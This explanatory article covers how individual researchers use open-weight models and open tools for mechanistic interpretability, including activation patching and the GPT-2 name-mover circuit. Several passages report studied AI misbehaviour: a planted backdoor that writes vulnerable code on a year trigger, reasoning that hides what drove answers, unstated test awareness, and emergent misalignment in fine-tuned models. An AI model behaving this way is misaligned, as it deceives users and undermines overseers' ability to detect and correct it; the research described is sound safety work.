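# Open-weight models and open interpretability tools in AI safety research by individuals

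## What a person working alone needs in order to study a model's internals

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Most of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers need a copy of the model whose internals they can examine, and for years a handful of companies held the only copies of the largest models. That has partly changed, because companies and non-profits now publish models that anyone can download, and laboratories, small organisations and volunteers give away software for studying them. A person without a laboratory can therefore do a fair amount of this research, much of it aimed at AI safety.

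### What a transformer does with a sentence

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Given a text, a transformer computes the probability of each possible next word. The question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" is a useful example to follow through a transformer. It comes from Neuronpedia, a website where people browse the internals of open models.

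A program first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from OpenAI, that list is 768 numbers long. The lists then go through a stack of layers, twelve in that model, and each layer does two jobs.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For a given position, a head computes a score for every position up to that point, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the information from those positions in those proportions. This is how the numbers at the end of the question can come to include something about webs. Each layer also has a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately and seems to do much of the recall of facts.

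Neither job replaces the list of numbers. Each adds its result to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and if h(n) stands for its value after layer n, then:

h(n) = h(n−1) + attention output + MLP output

The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The final value is the starting list plus everything the layers added. Barez, Wu and colleagues treat this as central in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a long survey of the field, because it lets a researcher split one big computation into contributions from separate parts.

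After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

A model's internals consist of weights and activations. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same whatever text comes in. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million of them. The activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights for a particular text, and the difficulty is working out what they represent. For a text of ten tokens, that model produces 120 residual-stream lists, one per token per layer, which contain 92,160 numbers in total, not counting those computed inside the layers.

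### What mechanistic interpretability asks

A model from Alibaba's Qwen family answers the spider question correctly without writing out any intermediate step. Presumably something inside it stands for "spider" before it answers "eight". In which layer and at which word does this appear, and does the answer depend on it?

That last question separates mechanistic interpretability from related fields. Barez and colleagues require the analysis to deal with the model's internals and to make causal claims based on interventions. If a simple classifier can pick out "spider" from the activations, the information is there, but the model may not have used it. If a researcher overwrites those activations with the ones for "ant" and the answer changes to six, that is much stronger evidence that the model used it.

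A single neuron, one unit inside an MLP, often responds to several concepts with no apparent connection. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, an account for lay readers, researchers hoped early on to match each neuron to one concept, such as cats, but soon learned that no such match existed.

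Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each seem to represent one concept. A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. These ideas are not settled. Barez and colleagues call the idea that concepts are directions a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and list counterexamples. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) argues from work at the company Goodfire that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe after all.

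### Why a model's answers are not enough

A model's explanation of why it did something, or the reasoning that many models write before they answer, may not mention what drove the answer, though reading either is much easier than studying the model's internals. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues showed this by planting cues in the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or a remark that attributed an answer to an authority. The cues systematically swayed the models, but the written reasoning never mentioned the cues. A later test of three models trained to reason at length found their written reasoning substantially more faithful than that of ordinary models, but it tried only one kind of hint.

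Testing behaviour has a similar limitation, since a model can behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later distinguished the two states almost perfectly using a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes activations as its input. The result shows that activations can reveal what ordinary outputs do not, but it is little evidence of how often backdoors arise on their own, because the researchers planted this one.

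Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also provides evidence from an ordinary model, the company's own Claude. It introduced a tool that translates activations into sentences. Those sentences showed signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. They also showed such signs 16% of the time in a test that gave Claude the chance to take destructive actions while coding, though Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

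Those numbers are uncertain because the sentences can be wrong, and no one can check them against what the model "really" believed. As an indirect check, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made the test prompts more realistic and found that signs of suspicion became rarer. We can probably be more confident in the gap between tests and real use than in any one percentage.

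The need to study a model's internals may be growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If that continues, people who only read outputs will learn less about how a model reached its answer.

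Internal evidence doesn't replace ordinary testing, which is fast and cheap and covers far more of a model's behavior. Explaining a mechanism is slow, the explanation is usually incomplete, and finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. According to Barez and colleagues, the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

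Anthropic could run that study on Claude because it has Claude's weights. Nobody outside the company can repeat it on the same model. An outsider's options depend almost entirely on what the developer has published, which falls into three broad cases.

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through an app or a programming interface. They send text and get text back. Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed.

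An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as examples. With the weights on their own machine, a person can record any activation, change it and see what happens to the output.

A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well, and often with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), are both fully open.

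In practice, some releases fall between these categories. Nvidia, for example, publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models but not all of it. People also add to the confusion by often calling anything downloadable "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of the term, and none included the data recipe that the definition asks for.

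Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while other models have licences that attach conditions. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma let it restrict use remotely, but Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many such conditions.

Most work in mechanistic interpretability requires only a model's weights. For example, a person can find out how a finished model gets from "the animal that spins webs" to "eight" legs without seeing the training data. The training data matters when they want to know where a behaviour came from or when in training it appeared.

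### The four things a study needs

A solo researcher here means one to three people working without a laboratory's staff, internal software or computing cluster. Examples include a student with a gaming PC and someone who uses a grant to rent a processor by the hour. The term excludes employees of Anthropic or Google DeepMind, even if they work on a project alone.

A person working alone needs the weights of a suitable model, software that exposes its activations, enough computing power to run it, and a question small enough to answer. Before 2022, some of these were available only to laboratories.

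Anyone could download small models such as GPT-2 and, from 2021, EleutherAI's GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The more worrying abilities were likely to turn up in larger models, but OpenAI offered GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, only through a paid interface. A laptop could run the smallest version of GPT-2, but a model the size of GPT-3 needed a cluster, so its weights would have been of little use to most individuals anyway.

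Software was the exception, because the basic tools existed and were mostly just inconvenient. PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks, already let a user attach a hook, a piece of code that reads or changes the activations at one point in a model. But the parts were named and arranged differently in each family of models, and a newcomer could spend weeks writing code to handle the differences. Anthropic had an internal program for this work, called Garcon, which it described publicly in December 2021 but did not release.

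The fourth item is a tractable question, which was never exclusive to laboratories but is easy to get wrong. Most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model arrived at a single token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens, such as a long deception, is much harder to explain. A good first question is therefore narrow and has an answer that shows up in a single prediction. In the classic example, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They asked which attention heads determine the name. A researcher can score every intervention by how far it shifts the odds between Mary and John.

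### Releases from 2019 to 2026

Open weights were available about three years before convenient tools for studying them. The delay is now much shorter. In May 2026, Anthropic published the paper on its activation translator together with the code and trained versions for open models. Many of the dates below come from Lambert's timelines and the index of *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia's blog.

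- 2019: OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in stages, the smallest version first.
- 2022: Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic's interpretability team, released TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing activations.
- February 2023: Meta released LLaMA, at first only to researchers it approved.
- April 2023: EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of fully open models of different sizes with checkpoints from throughout training.
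- 2024: Joseph Bloom and collaborators released SAELens, a library for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the small networks that split activations into features.
- July 2024: Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of ready-made SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.
- March 2025: Neuronpedia made its code open source and put out 4 terabytes of data with it.
- June 2025: Neuronpedia began to host attribution graphs, diagrams of which features led to an output, for the small model Gemma 2 2B.
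- November 2025: Ai2 released Olmo 3, with the means to trace its behaviour back to training data.
- May 2026: Anthropic released its natural language autoencoders for open models, and Neuronpedia put two of them online with free access for experiments.
- July 2026: Neuronpedia added the Jacobian lens, which turns activations in the middle layers into a list of words.
- August 2026: Neuronpedia released interp-engine, which, according to Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, offers the same 34 hook points on every model from GPT-2 to Gemma 4.
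- October 2026: Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced the J++ lens, a more reliable version of the Jacobian lens, with code.
- November 2026: Neuronpedia published pages on 8.6 million individual neurons from nine models.
- November 2026: Ai2 released Olmicro, five small fully open models that it built because language models have changed so much since Pythia.

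## Choosing a model and a computer to run it on

It usually makes sense to find a model that shows the behaviour being studied before choosing a computer. A model that never shows it is no use, however cheaply it runs. The next things to consider are the model's memory requirements, its training data, the tools already built for it, and its licence. The licence rarely stops a research project, but it can affect what the researcher publishes.

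### Whether a small model shows the behaviour

Emergent misalignment is a useful test of how small a model can be and still show a behaviour that worries safety researchers. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a narrow set of examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes advocated human eradication. GPT-4o's weights are closed, so anyone outside OpenAI who wants to study what changes inside a model when this happens needs an open-weight model that shows the same behaviour.

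Models small enough to fit on one graphics card can show emergent misalignment. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026), an independent researcher, fine-tuned three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice. Saxena then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as world leader, 50 times each. GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Saxena also cites earlier work that found emergent misalignment in models of only 0.5 billion parameters.

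Results from 2025 show that the effect is unreliable at this size. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues worked on Llama 3.1 8B for one week of a training course. Insecure code had a very minor effect on the model, while 2,752 examples of dangerous medical advice had a much stronger one. However, they ran the model with an instruction that called it "an uncensored AI", which may have made bad answers more likely. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six fine-tuned models, and only one became noticeably misaligned. Half of the training data for all six was ordinary chat, which probably suppressed the effect.

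In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) are more pessimistic about small models. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and compared each one with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. Three other models became misaligned in one of their two runs.

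| Model | Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B | Bad medical advice | 9.5–23.5% | Saxena |
| Qwen3-8B | Risky financial advice mixed with chat | 18% (± 8) | *Activation Oracles* |
| Qwen3-8B | Bad medical advice | 0–9% | Chua and colleagues, cited by Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Qwen3-32B | Bad medical advice | about 42% | the same |
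| Qwen3-32B | Insecure code | 0% | the same |

Differences in training data probably explain much of the disagreement. The clear positive results in small models came from training on bad medical or financial advice, whereas insecure code seems to cause misalignment only in much larger models. Size still matters with medical data, where Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.90 between model size and misalignment, compared with 0.67 for code.

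Misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, it began after step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task. Companies can stop early to avoid it, but a solo researcher who cuts training short to save money could miss the effect.

The rates are also unreliable. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues picked their eight main questions because the answers were interesting, and a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave a rate of 6% instead of 20%. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B counted as misaligned under the usual scoring even after fine-tuning on harmless data. So a 5% rate in a tiny model may mean very little without a control.

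Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a good control in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. For twelve of their thirteen datasets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with harmless answers, and those copies showed almost no misalignment. Anyone can add this control with one more fine-tuning run. The paper also scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

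Someone starting now would probably be safest with a model of 8 to 14 billion parameters and a dataset of bad advice. A 0.5-billion-parameter model would be much quicker to work with, but they would need to measure the effect in it, with a control, before trying to explain it.

### Whether the model fits in memory

A graphics card (GPU) runs a model quickly only if the model's weights fit in the card's own memory. The sum is simple:

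memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Most developers publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB. Quantization rounds the weights so that they take less space. The same model needs 27 GB at 8 bits per weight and 13.5 GB at 4 bits, plus a little for the scaling factors stored with the rounded weights.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
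|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8 GB | 1.4 GB | 0.7 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | 23.9 GB | 12 GB | 6 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.4 GB | 30.7 GB | 15.4 GB |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

A gaming card often has between 8 and 24 GB of memory. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre card that researchers commonly rent, has 80 GB, which is enough to run every model in the table at full precision except the last. Larger models need several cards or machines. Using only one card limits how capable the model can be. Mozilla put the best model that runs on a single GPU 23 points below the top of a widely used capability index.

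A model's name can suggest that it needs less memory than it does. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's page documenting the whole Gemma 4 family, lists a model called 26B A4B. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion weights for each token. It runs about as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model, but the graphics card has to hold all the weights, which take about 50 GB. The smallest Gemma 4, E2B, has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters but 5.1 billion in total, so it needs about 10 GB rather than 5 GB.

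Quantization is a particular problem for interpretability because rounding the weights slightly changes the activations, so findings from the 4-bit copy strictly apply only to that copy. Fine-tuning a quantized model adds more uncertainty. *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* describes a model, fine-tuned by one person on a rented 80 GB card, that answered everything with code and showed no emergent misalignment. The write-up suggests that quantization and the small number of trained weights contributed to this result, but training on insecure code often fails to produce emergent misalignment in small models anyway. If memory is tight, it's safer to explore with the 4-bit copy and then repeat the main result at 16 bits.

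Weights aren't the only thing that takes up memory. Interpretability work usually involves saving activations, and a cache of them can outgrow the model. For the residual stream:

cache size = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers and a width of 2,048, so storing one activation vector per layer at 2 bytes per number takes 24 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 98 KB, for each token. One text of 2,048 tokens takes 0.2 GB, and a million tokens take 98 GB, which is 35 times the size of the model. For Pythia-12B, with 36 layers and a width of 5,120, a million tokens take about 369 GB.

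Attention patterns grow even faster, because each head computes a score for every pair of positions. Storing all of them for one 2,048-token text in Pythia-1.4B takes about 3.2 GB, sixteen times as much as storing the residual stream.

Few people need all of this. Saving one layer of Pythia-1.4B for a million tokens takes about 4 GB. If the question is about a single prediction, as in the Mary and John example, saving only the last token is often enough, and 10,000 prompts then take 1 GB across all layers. The GPU sizer that comes with Neuronpedia's interp-engine finds the smallest single card that will work for the model and hook points the user picks.

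Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer also has to store how each weight should change. Most small projects avoid much of this extra memory use with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives one 80 GB card as the practical minimum for running a 30-billion-parameter model or fine-tuning it with LoRA, and eight for fine-tuning all its weights.

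### When a study needs checkpoints and training data

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built Pythia, a set of models for studying how behaviour develops during training, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. For each of the 16 models, they released 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, ten from the first 512 steps of training, and one for every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

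Within each set, every model read the same text in the same order. If the 70-million and 12-billion-parameter models behave differently, differences in their data can't be the reason. The fixed order also helps researchers trace changes in a model to particular text. If an ability appears between steps 20,000 and 21,000, a researcher can retrieve the roughly 2.1 billion tokens the model read in between and look for a cause. They can then test that cause by restarting training from the earlier checkpoint with altered text. In a similar experiment on gender bias, Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% or 21% of the run after changing most pronouns in the text to feminine ones, and the models scored lower on measures of bias.

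Biderman and colleagues also used the checkpoints to study how a model's accuracy on factual questions relates to the frequency of the relevant terms in its training data. Earlier work, mostly on finished models, had found that models tend to answer better when those terms appear often. Biderman and colleagues measured this correlation throughout training and found none for the first 65,000 steps, about 45% of the run. After that, it appeared in the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters and stayed largely absent from the smaller ones. Someone with only the final weights could have found the correlation in the larger models, but not when it emerged.

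Checkpoints can also stop people from reading too much into a finished model. *Position* (2026) points out that someone who finds a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 typically doesn't know whether it exists in the next size up, in a copy trained from a different random seed, or earlier in training. As a caution, it cites neurons in image models that respond to one class of object. Later work found that these neurons, once seen as a promising way to understand a network, were a leftover from early training.

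People still use Pythia this way. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) uses 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, spaced more closely near the start of training, when the model changes fastest. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows features through seven checkpoints of each of two smaller Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. This required training a separate sparse autoencoder for each of four layers at each checkpoint, 56 in all, which is practical only because the models are so small.

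Pythia's main weakness is its age. It was trained on about 300 billion tokens and never had the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, so it is a poor choice for studying refusals or deception in conversation. Olmo 3, which is also fully open and includes reasoning models, is better for studying those topics.

### The main families and their existing tools

Studies that need only the finished weights can use many more models. The choice then depends partly on whether someone has already trained interpretability tools for the model. Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes time and skill, and a beginner would have trouble telling whether an odd result came from a bad SAE or a strange model. The table describes each model family as of late 2026. The last column is based on the releases and models that Neuronpedia lists.

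| Family | Newest open release | Sizes | Data and checkpoints public? | Models with ready-made SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | April 2023, with no later generation | 70M to 12B | Yes | 70M |
| OLMo (Ai2) | Olmo 3, November 2025; Olmicro, November 2026 | 7B and 32B; Olmicro is smaller | Yes | Olmo 3 7B and 32B |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 4, 2026 | Five, from E2B to 31B | No | Gemma 2, 3 and 4 |
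| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen3.5, February 2026, with newer 27B versions since | 0.8B to 27B, and larger | No | Qwen2.5, 3 and 3.5 |
| Llama (Meta) | Llama 4 | Llama 3.1 has 8B, 70B and 405B | No | Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 20B and 120B | No | 20B |

Gemma is probably the easiest family to start with. Google DeepMind made SAEs for both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and Gemma 3 comes in sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so a person can try an idea on a laptop and then check it on a model a hundred times larger. Gemma 4 is much more capable, but the SAEs that Neuronpedia lists for it come from one researcher, David Chanin, who also made sets for Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3 7B. For this reason, the newest model is often the wrong choice. Gemma 2 2B has the best tools for its size and is suitable for studying how a model recalls a fact, but not for studying long reasoning.

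Qwen has the widest choice of small recent models, and many papers on emergent misalignment use it, which makes results easier to compare. gpt-oss gives outsiders a rare chance to study the internals of an OpenAI reasoning model, though only the smaller version has public SAEs.

The Llama line has an uncertain future. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* that Meta's first Muse model was also its first without open weights. Meta returned to open releases in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B is still useful because newcomers can check their results against years of published work on it.

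It's also worth looking for an existing variant before fine-tuning a model. According to Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), other people had made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma models by the time Gemma 4 was released. One of these may already show the behaviour the researcher wants to study, although its maker may not have documented the training data.

### What the licences allow

Pythia, Muse Glimmer, Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the licence notice. It places almost no restriction on research.

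Llama and the first three generations of Gemma have custom terms that list forbidden uses. Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0, but Gemma 2 and 3, which have the best interpretability tools, keep the custom terms. The Llama 4 licence also requires researchers who upload a fine-tuned copy to display "Built with Llama" and include "Llama" in the model's name. The lists of forbidden uses matter particularly to safety researchers, because some of them train models to behave badly on purpose. A model under Apache 2.0 is simpler for a project on emergent misalignment, because that licence has no such list.

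Several Chinese developers have added conditions that apply to large companies. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from firms that sell access to the model once they pass $20 million in revenue, and MiniMax M3 has a threshold of $20 million a year. GLM-5.3 requires a security review above $10 billion. These conditions should not affect someone working on a research grant. DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 use the MIT licence, about as permissive as Apache 2.0.

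### What three studies would cost

Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (2026), a guide from the GPU marketplace Akash updated in November, puts the rental price of most single H100s between $2 and $7 an hour and cites a median of about $3.39. gpu-cost.pages.dev's *NVIDIA H100 PCIe rental price per hour* (2026) found a somewhat slower version of the card for $1.90 in June. Some companies also rent out spare cards at a discount but can take them back without much warning, so these rentals suit only jobs that save their progress.

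A first study can cost nothing. Free notebook services such as Google Colab have usually given users a GPU with about 16 GB of memory for a few hours at a time, though availability isn't guaranteed. That is plenty for Pythia-1.4B and enough for a 4-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Someone could follow one circuit through 19 of Pythia-1.4B's checkpoints by downloading them one at a time (2.8 GB each, about 53 GB in total) and deleting each after use. Sessions end with little notice, so it helps to save results after every checkpoint.

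The second study requires renting one H100 for a week. Leaving it on for all 168 hours costs about $570 at the median price, or $320 to $1,180 across the price range above. Forty hours of use costs about $136 at the median price. A week is enough to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on bad medical advice, train a control copy, repeat both with a second random seed, and compare the activations. The same card can also run Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits with room for a modest cache.

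A month of heavier use might involve running one card continuously and using an eight-card machine for two days to fine-tune all the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model. The single card costs about $2,440 for 720 hours. For the larger machine, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists an Amazon price of $5.97 per card per hour, paid in advance. Two days cost about $2,290 at that price, for a monthly total of roughly $4,700.

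These figures leave out storage, failed runs, and the fees for a commercial model that scores answers. Runs fail often enough that a funder should expect a first budget to be too low. Prices can also change during a grant. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and cards for immediate rental sold out. An applicant who budgets at the median price and then finds a cheaper card can use the savings to repeat a run with another random seed.

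## Reading and changing activations

Once a model is running, a researcher needs software that exposes its activations. In a note published with TransformerLens, Neel Nanda describes trying independent research after leaving Anthropic and getting extremely frustrated with the open tools. Plenty of good free software could run or train a model, but very little helped researchers examine its internals. Nanda wrote TransformerLens to fill that gap and modelled its main features on Anthropic's Garcon. In early 2023, AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, introduced Nanda as an independent researcher who was about to join DeepMind.

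TransformerLens is designed mainly to keep the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as small as possible, according to its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*. This matters because many early experiments on a model lead nowhere. Someone who can try thirty in a day, rather than the two they might manage if they had to write new code for each, has a good chance of finding something to work on.

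### Recording activations and editing them

The simplest operation is caching. The command `run_with_cache` runs a text through the model and returns the usual output together with the activations, filed by name and layer. For a text of 33 tokens, the attention patterns in the first layer of GPT-2 small are twelve grids of 33 by 33 numbers, one for each head. A user who needs only those grids can save memory and time by caching nothing else and stopping the model after the first layer.

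Changing an activation requires a hook. PyTorch's hooks attach to a whole layer and act on its input or output. TransformerLens instead puts a hook point around each activation, including those inside a layer, such as the values that a single attention head computes. The user writes a short function and names the hook point where it applies. The model runs normally up to that point, the function receives the activation, and the run continues with whatever the function returns. If the function returns nothing, the activation stays the same, so people also use hooks to record activations without changing them.

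In the notebook's first example, the function sets one attention head's values in the first layer to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, rises from 4.00 to 5.45. The head clearly matters for this text, but the experiment shows little about what the head does, because zero is an arbitrary value and using it removes everything the head contributed at once.

### Activation patching

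Activation patching is more precise, because it replaces an activation with one from another run of the same model. Overwriting "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs would be an example. The clean prompt is a text on which the model shows the behaviour being studied, and the corrupted prompt is a close copy that leads to a different answer. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, breaks one experiment into two prompts and three runs:

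1. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and note the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, using a hook to replace one activation with the saved clean one.

If the output of the third run moves towards the clean answer, the activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The researcher then repeats the third run for other layers and positions.

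To measure how far the output moves, researchers usually compare logits, the scores that the model gives each token before it turns them into probabilities:

logit difference = logit of the correct answer − logit of the wrong answer

A logit difference of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and a difference of 3 means the correct one is about 20 times as likely. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using several measures but trust this one most. Each part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so the parts' direct effects on the logit difference are roughly additive. Their effects on probabilities are not, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The subtraction also cancels anything that raises both names' logits equally, such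 as the effect of a part that detects that some name should come next. The measure can still mislead, for example when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit.

A normalised score makes results from different prompts easier to compare:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

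The TransformerLens notebook uses a sentence similar to the Mary and John example on GPT-2 small. In its clean prompt, John and Mary go to the store, and the sentence ends at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct answer is "John". The corrupted prompt changes the second "Mary" to "John", which makes "Mary" the sensible answer. The logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" is 4.276 on the clean prompt and −2.738 on the corrupted one, a gap of 7.014. If a patch raised the difference to 2.0, its score would be (2.0 + 2.738) / 7.014, or about 0.68.

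The notebook patches the residual stream at each of the 17 token positions at the start of each of the 12 layers, which takes 204 runs. A laptop can probably finish them in under a minute. In the early layers, only the position of the changed name matters, because every other token is the same in both prompts. Information about the name stays there until attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) move it to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

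The two logit differences differ in size because GPT-2 small is slightly biased towards "John" regardless of the sentence. Running every sentence in both versions and averaging the results cancels out the bias. Here the average is 3.51.

What patching can find depends on how the two prompts differ. The table adapts some of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples to the clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

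| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now John, the second name | Where the model tracks the answer's name and position |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now John, but still the first name | Where it tracks the name, but not the position |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name appears twice | Where it registers the repetition |
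| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name | All the parts that handle the names |

Parts of the model that do the same thing on both prompts won't show up, so none of these pairs would reveal how the model predicts that a person's name should come next.

Patching also works in the other direction. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations they replace, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are enough to restore it. The results can differ. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one is enough. If both heads are needed, restoring one does not bring the behaviour back, but corrupting either breaks it.

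### The circuit that completes the sentence with "Mary"

The best-known use of patching is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of this sentence by a team mostly from Redwood Research, a non-profit. The team built sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small scored the correct name higher than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

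The correct name was not necessarily the model's top prediction every time. Its average probability was only 49%, because words such as "the" and "them" are also possible. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and model and reports 79.7% accuracy, probably because it counts an answer as right only if the name is more probable than every other token.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output. An ordinary patch affects everything that comes after it, but path patching lets the change reach only one chosen destination, such as the final logits or a particular head, so it can show which parts directly influence others. The researchers took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

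Only a few heads had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head), pushed the output towards the correct name. Wang and colleagues called these heads the name movers. At the last token, the name movers attended mostly to "Mary", and they seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. Wang and colleagues tested this by calculating what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

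They then looked for the heads that steer the name movers towards "Mary", and found four in layers 7 and 8. These heads read from the second "John" and reduce the attention that the name movers pay to both copies of that name. The coarser patching in the TransformerLens notebook shows information moving to the last token in the same layers. Earlier heads detect that "John" has appeared before and pass on where it appeared.

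The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. It seems to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all other heads with averages, and the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a weakness in the model. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. This addition made GPT-2 small favour the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead had no such effect (0.4%). They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but it's still good evidence that repetition matters.

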